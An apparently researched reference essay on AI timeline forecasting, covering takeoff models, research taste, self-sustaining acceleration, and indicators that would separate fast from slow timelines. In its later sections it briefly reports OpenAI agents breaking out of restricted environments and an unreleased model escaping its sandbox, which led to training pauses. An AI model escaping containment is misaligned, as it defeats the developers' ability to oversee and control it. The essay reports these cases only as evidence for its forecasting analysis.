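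| Result of 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The paper calls these figures naive extrapolations, not forecasts. They depend mainly on the assumption that every part of research taste, including the ability to choose good questions, improves as fast in real frontier research as experimental taste does on TasteVal's eight tasks. Tests show no comparable improvement in choosing questions.

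For a rough estimate, suppose that overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and question choice, so that the two count equally. Suppose also that experimental taste doubles every 4.6 points and question choice every 15.7 points, which was TasteVal's rate before December 2025. Overall taste would then double every 7.1 points, close to the 8 that Kokotajlo had already assumed, and most of the change in the forecast would probably disappear.

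The measured rate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points, and a rate at the slow end would move Kokotajlo's date slightly later. The projection holds only if the recent pace continues for years.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues approach the same problem from economics. They ask whether AI is good enough at AI research for progress to keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power stop growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

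A more capable AI raises research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than one. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been growing about threefold a year, which gives the link between them a strength of one. They estimate that multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report.

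If each one-point gain in the index raises research effort by 9%, the loop adds to progress but dies out. After an outside improvement raises the index by one point, the extra research effort makes algorithms about 9% more efficient, which adds roughly another 0.6 points. The next two rounds add about 0.3 and 0.2 points, and the total gain, including the original point, eventually reaches about 2.4 points. At 15%, every round would add a full point, so the gains would continue indefinitely.

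The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency is growing tenfold a year, not threefold. At that rate, the required figure would fall to about 7%, and progress would already be sustaining itself. But a tenfold rate fits badly with their other numbers. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, it implies that records on Epoch's index should rise by about 25 points a year, whereas they have been rising by about 14.

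The bar may also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, each point would have to add about 23%. Cunningham and colleagues stress the uncertainty, see signs that AI's contribution is rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

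Their estimate leaves out taste as a separate influence, so Sherburn added it. A doubling of taste every 4.6 points makes computing power for experiments about 15% more productive per point, almost exactly the required amount. The remaining unknown is how much more research a better model gets out of the same computing power. For most of the plausible range of that unknown, progress would then sustain itself in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people.

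Laboratories aren't close to that yet. If a third of research spending still goes to people and more than about 30% to experiments, the loop can't sustain itself anywhere in that range. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, and that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs. So taste could become decisive once AI runs the whole process, but it matters much less while people still do much of it.

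Lagging capabilities can also interrupt an acceleration after it starts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes only one of them ten times more efficient. Total efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.8, as in Amdahl's law, and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because AI is better at some parts of the work than others. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work people are paid for. In that case, a forecaster who saw AI research speeding up would be wrong to infer that general automation was near.

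### How much research AI already leads

In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Sherburn cites the post as evidence that agents are automating a large part of AI research. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

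By Amdahl's law, if that 26% took no time and nothing else became faster, the company's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work that Claude leads is easier or less important than the rest. The remaining 74% probably includes more of the work that AI does badly, so extending the rise from February to August, which puts full automation within months, may give too early a date.

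Public measures of progress show a smaller speedup than the doubling METR found in its assessment of Anthropic. The record score on Epoch's index rose by about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 14 a year between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Any effect of the research that Claude led in August will mostly show up in models released later.

Scientists in other fields also describe tasks speeding up more than discovery. In the Google survey that Gamble describes, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of their work over the past two years. In a 40-hour week, the seven hours they reported saving would make the same work 1.2 times as fast. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. The survey didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses piling up, so the growing backlog may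 not contain more discoveries.

Mihai Codreanu, a Google economist who co-led the study, expects faster progress in fields where researchers can test ideas on a computer. AI research is one of these fields, so it could speed up much earlier than biology or materials science. If a milestone requires AI to transform the laboratory sciences, its date depends more on how fast people can run physical experiments.

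### Why the forecasts differ

The forecasts below refer to very different events.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja, October 2025 | A public model scores above 95% on the ten-ability profile | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AI can do all of a laboratory's coding | Median mid-2032 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
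| Kokotajlo's settings, August 2026 | Superintelligence | Median mid-2030 |
| The same settings with TasteVal's rate | Superintelligence | Median late 2028 |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI academics, 2023 | AI could fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 |

The last two rows come from the same survey, which AI Futures Project cites as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the question. A machine that outperforms people at every possible task could presumably do every job, so the automation of every job should be possible no later than the arrival of such a machine. The respondents put it 69 years later. Wording alone can therefore shift a forecast more than any of the disagreements about particular capabilities. The survey also predates reasoning models, so its dates are weak evidence of what the same people would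 expect now.

Definitions can't fully explain the difference between the forecasts, because Kokotajlo's settings put superintelligence two years before Lifland's date for automated coding, although superintelligence is far harder to achieve. The gap comes partly from the eight months of progress between the two forecasts and partly from Lifland's caution. His settings gave late 2030, and he added about a year and a half, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His 80% range for automated coding runs from mid-2027 to 2085.

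Even for a fixed milestone, assumptions about lagging capabilities can move the forecast date considerably. In Kokotajlo's simulations, assuming that taste improves faster brings superintelligence forward by 1.6 years. Changing the assumption about whether longer tasks get easier to master moves the date of automated coding by up to 21 years. METR's simpler model doesn't separate taste from engineering, which makes it easier to fit to data but unable to show what would happen if one of them lagged.

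Timelines can depend as much on the order in which capabilities arrive as on how far behind each one is. Continual learning is an example. Kokotajlo names it and learning from less data as the two most plausible limitations of current methods, and says he doesn't know whether human-level performance is a few years away or much further. But he thinks AI might automate AI research without continual learning, and that the faster research would then produce it. Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI won't automate most jobs until it can learn on the job.

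## Observations that would separate fast from slow timelines

Forecasters who disagree about dates can still agree in advance on what each would expect to see. Here, a fast timeline means that AI can automate most cognitive work by about 2030, and a slow one means that this is still far off in 2035. Newman wrote his two scenarios in early 2025 to produce a list of things to watch, and we now have almost two years of evidence to compare with it.

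### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator separates two scenarios only if it is much likelier in one than in the other. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(observation if fast) / P(observation if slow).

Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.6 on a fast timeline and 0.2 on a slow one. If it appears, even odds become 3 to 1 in favour of fast. If it doesn't, they become 2 to 1 in favour of slow, because the probabilities of not seeing it are 0.4 and 0.8. These odds compare only the two scenarios. Newman's scenarios are extremes, so odds of 3 to 1 might mean 30% for fast, 10% for slow and 60% for something in between.

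Many striking events don't help distinguish fast from slow timelines because both sides expect them. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still not generate great business ideas or important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. A forecaster who had worked on *AI 2027* agreed with that part, so neither will have much reason to change their mind if it proves correct.

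A useful indicator must also appear early enough to act on, and AI inventing a new field of science would probably come too late. But an indicator with an early deadline can miss it and still appear soon afterward. Ryan Greenblatt had thought very fast progress in 2025 might bring a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he noted that this hadn't happened and judged AGI before 2029 substantially less likely. METR then measured a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February 2026. Doubling every four months from GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours would have reached eight hours in about March 2026, so the result came late for his scenario but slightly early for that trend. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes a similar case, in which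 a forecaster made software predictions on 14 January 2026 and found them much too conservative a month later.

Finally, a useful indicator is hard to meet by training for it. If developers can practise for a test until a model passes with probability 0.9 on a fast timeline and 0.7 on a slow one, a pass moves even odds only to about 1.3 to 1. Automatic scoring adds to the problem because it can pass work that people would reject. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. Under the maintainers' review, Claude Sonnet 4.5's implied time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to 8. A forecaster would learn more from tracking growth in the time horizon under that review.

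### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several indicators is valid only if the indicators are independent within each scenario. Suppose two indicators each have a probability of 0.6 on a fast timeline and 0.2 on a slow one. If they are independent, seeing both moves even odds to 9 to 1 in favor of a fast timeline. If one always accompanies the other, seeing both moves even odds only to 3 to 1. In an intermediate case, once one has appeared, the other has a probability of 0.8 on a fast timeline and 0.6 on a slow one. Seeing both then gives odds of 4 to 1.

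The error grows with a longer list. Nine indicators with a ratio of 3 each would multiply to almost 20,000 to 1, which no list of technology trends could justify. Newman's indicators share causes. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he expects that better reasoning and use of context will make systems harder to trick, and that greater flexibility will overcome barriers to adoption. Most of the items together are therefore closer to two or three pieces of evidence than to nine.

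Forecasters can also count the same news more than once if they treat many people's reactions to one model release as independent observations. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines spread after OpenAI's first reasoning models, fell out of favour in late 2025 and returned in early 2026. It argues that AI became a little more useful every month over the same period.

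### Newman's list after two years

The verdicts in this table are this reference's own inference, not Newman's.

| What Newman expected on a fast timeline | Evidence to December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gains spread beyond mathematics and code | Models design better political science studies than a leading scholar, but choose weaker questions | Partly met |
| AI works outside the chat window, finding what it needs in company files | The best agents find at least half of the hidden facts in a fictional company's records, but still trust outdated plans | Partly met |
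| Systems resist trickery | Agents found training methods that reduce jailbreaks in small models, which doesn't show how deployed agents fare | Unclear |
| Agents pursue goals in open environments over long periods | Agents do much of the programming at AI companies but failed at two open-ended research projects | Partly met |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Agents ported half a million lines of code in 11 days, and OpenAI's agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | Met in software, unclear elsewhere |
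| Adoption spreads beyond early users because AI adapts as a new employee would | Cloud revenue is growing fast, but agents still learn little about an individual job | Unclear |
| A larger model brings gains on many fronts, preferably in 2025 | Much bigger training runs brought only moderately faster progress in 2025 | Not met in 2025, unclear since |
| Capital spending keeps growing geometrically | Four companies spent 84% more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier | Met |
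| At least one major breakthrough a year | No publicly known technique since 2024 has had an effect comparable to reasoning models | Not visibly met |

Newman expected that if AGI were a few years away, there would be major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Actual progress has fallen short of that, but it also fits badly with his slow scenario, in which commentators are still announcing the "Year of the Agent" well past 2030. In programming, 2026 was plausibly that year. Willison writes that agent-based engineering really took off in 2026 at OpenAI and almost everywhere else. This is evidence against the slow scenario for work with clear tests, such as programming, but much weaker evidence against it for other work.

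The strongest evidence for the slow scenario is the lack of a clear breakthrough. Newman was looking for a fundamentally new technique, preferably one that enabled continuous learning, access to knowledge in the world or robust work over several hours. Agents did get better at working for several hours, but apparently through steady improvement. The jumps on ARC-AGI-3 and TasteVal might be examples of the threshold effects he had allowed for. A forecaster who counts them as breakthroughs should also say what would not have counted, because otherwise any result could satisfy the indicator.

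Resistance to trickery is hard to grade because the best-known incidents of 2026 didn't test it. Newman was worried about outsiders fooling an agent into doing something harmful or foolish, whereas in those incidents OpenAI's agents broke out of restricted environments. A falling success rate for a fixed set of attacks also wouldn't be enough to show that agents had become harder to fool, since real attackers change their methods.

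Cloud revenue is a similarly flawed measure of AI adoption, because AI companies are themselves large cloud customers. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion, as Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports. These figures don't show how many ordinary businesses use AI, let alone whether it fits in as a new colleague would.

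### What capital spending shows

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports $207 billion for the quarter. Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon, which includes finance leases, is higher than Finance.ua's by about the difference between the two totals.

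Newman watched spending because it determines the resources available for AI and shows how confident the companies are. Spending is better evidence of resources than of confidence. The Business Times notes that investors worry about overspending and about falling behind rivals, and a company afraid of falling behind may spend heavily without expecting AGI soon. Companies also commit much of the money in advance. At the end of September, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, so its spending in 2027 will partly reflect decisions it made in 2026 or earlier.

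A sharp cut in investment would therefore be better evidence about timelines than another increase, which would tell us little. Newman's slow scenario includes a temporary pullback in investment. One commenter on his post described an even slower scenario, in which companies limit their investment because they struggle to profit from large models. There are signs of strain. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital investment, was $62 billion over the latest 12 months, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet's shares dropped more than 10% after it reported its results.

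Fitzgerald thinks the four are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. That would be a record, but only about 37% above the middle of the 2026 range, which is less than half the latest annual growth rate. Forecasters should decide before the figures arrive whether that would count as continued geometric growth.

### The tests Ruthenis and Kokotajlo discussed

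Thane Ruthenis and Daniel Kokotajlo tried to find an observation that would change Ruthenis's mind about language models. Ruthenis eventually said he would update strongly if a model, or a team of agents built on it, could solve ever harder research problems as it received more serial compute, in which each step builds on the one before. Serial compute would have to help much more than parallel compute, which runs many separate attempts at once, and the human attention needed would have to stay nearly constant.

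The comparison with parallel compute is meant to exclude brute force. Ruthenis thought that without it, o3 might already have passed by generating thousands of answers and choosing the most common one. Kokotajlo asked whether steady improvement on mathematics benchmarks would count, if a model solved much harder problems with a billion tokens than with a million. Ruthenis said no, because a model could keep generating proofs and checking them until one worked. He would accept similar improvement on more open-ended work, such as METR's tasks, or reasoning that showed a strategic approach to the mathematics.

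No published experiment meets all these conditions. The agents that found the Navier–Stokes proof averaged only about 13 million tokens each, and the result doesn't show how much depended on the depth of each agent's work and how much on the number of agents. TasteVal's best models kept improving late in a run, but they had a score to guide them. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score, which is the case Ruthenis cared most about, and they gained little from most of their six days.

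Kokotajlo, who can't code, also suggested testing whether agents could build machine learning experiments or websites from his descriptions at least as quickly and well as a competent professional. This has largely happened for small experiments, since agents in Kanke's study and in TasteVal ran experiments that others had only described. The record is weaker for larger systems, since OpenAI's agents succeed without help on only 43% of tasks that involve building research infrastructure.

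Ruthenis suggested a harsher version of this test. His view would be wrong if agents displaced substantial numbers of software engineers above entry level in 2025 or 2026, while evidence that he was right would build up only gradually, with each year that passed without such displacement. Job cuts don't settle whether this is happening, because companies may make them either because AI does the work or because AI uses up the money. Finance.ua reports that Microsoft offered voluntary redundancy to about 60,000 employees to control its budget, during a period of record spending on data centres.

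Kokotajlo's last main proposal was to give an agent his notes on an AI safety research agenda and let it carry out the work and report the results, with one 20-minute conversation a day. Ruthenis expected AI to manage this at about the same time as it passed his own test. He thought it might come sooner, because a project of fixed length could still be completed using stored templates, or later, if long reasoning turned out to be very expensive.

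Anthropic's automated researchers came close on narrow problems, but people had chosen the behaviours to fix and the benchmarks. The shadow evaluations had a broader question but no conversations with people. Daily conversations over the six days would total two hours, which might be enough for a researcher to point out that a dataset was too small. The agents might still ignore the advice, as they had ignored similar criticism from other AI tools. Repeating the evaluations with a daily conversation would be an easy way to find out. Until someone does, the result of this test is also unclear.

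### What the participants have said since

In *A Bear Case*, published on 5 March 2025, Ruthenis (2025) restated his expectation that none of the known ways of improving AI would be enough for AGI. He found that recent releases, including Claude Code and GPT-4.5, largely matched his expectations, but he was still watching for better agents and for gains from longer reasoning. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, he had named the real performance of o3 and GPT-5 or GPT-6 as a decisive test. GPT-6 Astra arrived 18 months after the March post. Its mathematics and its handling of unfamiliar games count against his forecast, while agents' failure to change course on open-ended research still fits it.

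In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and his colleagues found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimated that progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, an event that the scenario places two years after its start would happen after two and a half years. But the 65% figure covers only what the forecasters could count, so it is weak evidence about AIs' taste or ability to learn on the job.

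The August update also lets forecasters base the date of automated coding on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programming, instead of on time horizons. Forecasters are much less uncertain about how large the uplift would be once coding is fully automated than about the matching time horizon. However, uplift is hard to observe. Newman had called AI's effect on AI research probably the most important question, but doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories would be able to see it.

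### The evidence AISI asked for

AISI proposed observations tied more closely to particular limitations. For work that is hard to verify, it suggested officially judged wins in contests that no program can grade, such as some essay prizes. There seems to be no public record of such a win by December 2026. An essay prize would be a fairly good indicator if the judges didn't know who wrote the entries, but a poor one if a company entered a thousand essays and announced only the one that won.

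AISI suggested higher validation rates for AI-generated hypotheses as a sign of progress in original insight. Individual successes have appeared, but calculating a rate also requires counting the failures. FrontierMath Erdős provides such a rate for mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 open problems. Laboratory science has no comparable measure, and Co-Scientist's idea for attacking the MYC protein apparently hasn't been tested in an experiment yet.

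AISI also mentioned AI-written papers in leading journals. Nature's papers on Co-Scientist and Robin don't clearly qualify, because they describe AI systems that assist researchers. An acceptance would mean little unless we also knew how many AI-written papers were submitted.

Two other signs that AISI suggested looking for have partly appeared. AISI proposed checking models' written reasoning for deliberate efforts to stay on task, and Claude Opus 5.0 wrote down stopping conditions in TasteVal when it had to think for longer. AISI also suggested watching for models that adapt their own weights in real products. Cursor's regular retraining only partly matches this, because Cursor's developers run the process.

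AISI extrapolated METR's trend, in which the length of software tasks that models can complete with 50% reliability doubles every seven months, and projected that models would reach month-long tasks by 2030. If that length doubles every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, models would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. Reaching that length by then would support continued fast growth in software, but not in work without clear tests.

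### What to watch for next

The observations below are this reference's own inferences from the evidence on each capability. They compare results over about the next year, or two generations of models, because a single score can't show a rate of progress.

| Capability | Observation | Result favouring fast | Result favouring slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original insight | How mathematicians use AI proofs | Several independent groups build on a definition that a model introduced | Models settle more problems, but people use only the answers |
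| Question choice | Agents and researchers divide equal budgets among their own ideas, and experts judge the results blind | Each generation clearly narrows the gap with researchers | The gap stays the same while study design improves |
| Experimental taste | TasteVal-style tasks with noisy results and no score | The compute multiplier passes 1 and keeps doubling within six months | Gains appear only where the agent can see a score |
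| Broad context | Company records in which one crucial fact is missing or out of date | Agents notice, and ask the right person | Retrieval is nearly perfect, but agents accept the first plausible answer |
| Learning on the job | An agent spends six months in one job, alongside a copy that loses its memory every day and a new employee | Its lead over the copy keeps growing at something like the employee's pace | Its lead levels off within days |
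| Long, open-ended work | Research questions with budgets of one, six and twenty days | Papers improve with time because agents drop failing approaches | The final paper is the first day's idea with more caveats |

Question choice probably deserves the most attention. Much of the case for superintelligence in the late 2020s assumes that all of research taste improves as fast as experimental taste, and no improvement in question choice would directly undermine that assumption. This evidence would also appear sooner than evidence from the use of AI-made definitions, which mathematicians take years to adopt.

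The evidence from learning on the job is more lopsided. Suppose that a steadily growing lead over the copy has a probability of 0.5 within two years on a fast timeline and 0.1 on a slow one. Seeing it would move even odds to 5 to 1 in favor of a fast timeline, but not seeing it would move them only to 5 to 9. Its absence is weaker evidence because such learning comes late on Kokotajlo's route to fast progress. Patel would give its absence more weight.

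An evaluator could base the support job in Newman's Second Thoughts essay on a newly released product, so that no model had seen its bugs in training. The agent would have to learn new features as they appeared and know when to ask a colleague for help. The essay also cites a broader test from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which an AI turns $100,000 into a million dollars of profit. This test would exercise several lagging abilities at once and is hard to practise for. But if thousands of agents tried it, a few would succeed by luck, so the number of attempts would have to be public.

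### Friction, pauses and secrecy

Slow adoption can make capable AI look weak. Newman didn't treat regulation or entrenched interests as evidence of slow technical progress unless they held back AI development itself. He made a partial exception for inertia, because people more easily adopt a tool that adapts to them. An evaluator could separate the causes by looking at companies that have already given an agent full access to their files and systems, where unwilling managers wouldn't explain its failures.

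Deliberate pauses affect the timing of every measure. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused training again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If a capability doubles every four months, an 11-day pause leaves it about 6% lower than it would have been, too little for any of these tests to detect.

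A lasting restriction could matter more. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier-model training when it resumed on 1 October. This might slow progress at finding information in open environments without affecting mathematics, and the resulting gap could be mistaken for a fundamental limitation. Longer pauses might even speed up some kinds of progress. One participant in the 2025 discussion feared that a halt to large training runs would lead skilled researchers to look for entirely new approaches. Pauses are also some evidence, though weak, for a fast timeline, because companies are more likely to stop when their models do something alarming.

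Secrecy mainly weakens the evidence from the absence of public reports. Suppose outsiders would hear about the earlier observation, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, only half the time. The probabilities of a public report fall to 0.3 and 0.1, so a report still moves even odds to 3 to 1 in favor of a fast timeline. The absence of a report moves even odds only to 7 to 9, instead of 1 to 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published previously unreported internal data and said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor autonomously. Outsiders learned this because Anthropic chose to publish it. The absence of a publicly known breakthrough since 2024 is therefore weaker evidence for a slow timeline than it would be if the laboratories published their methods.
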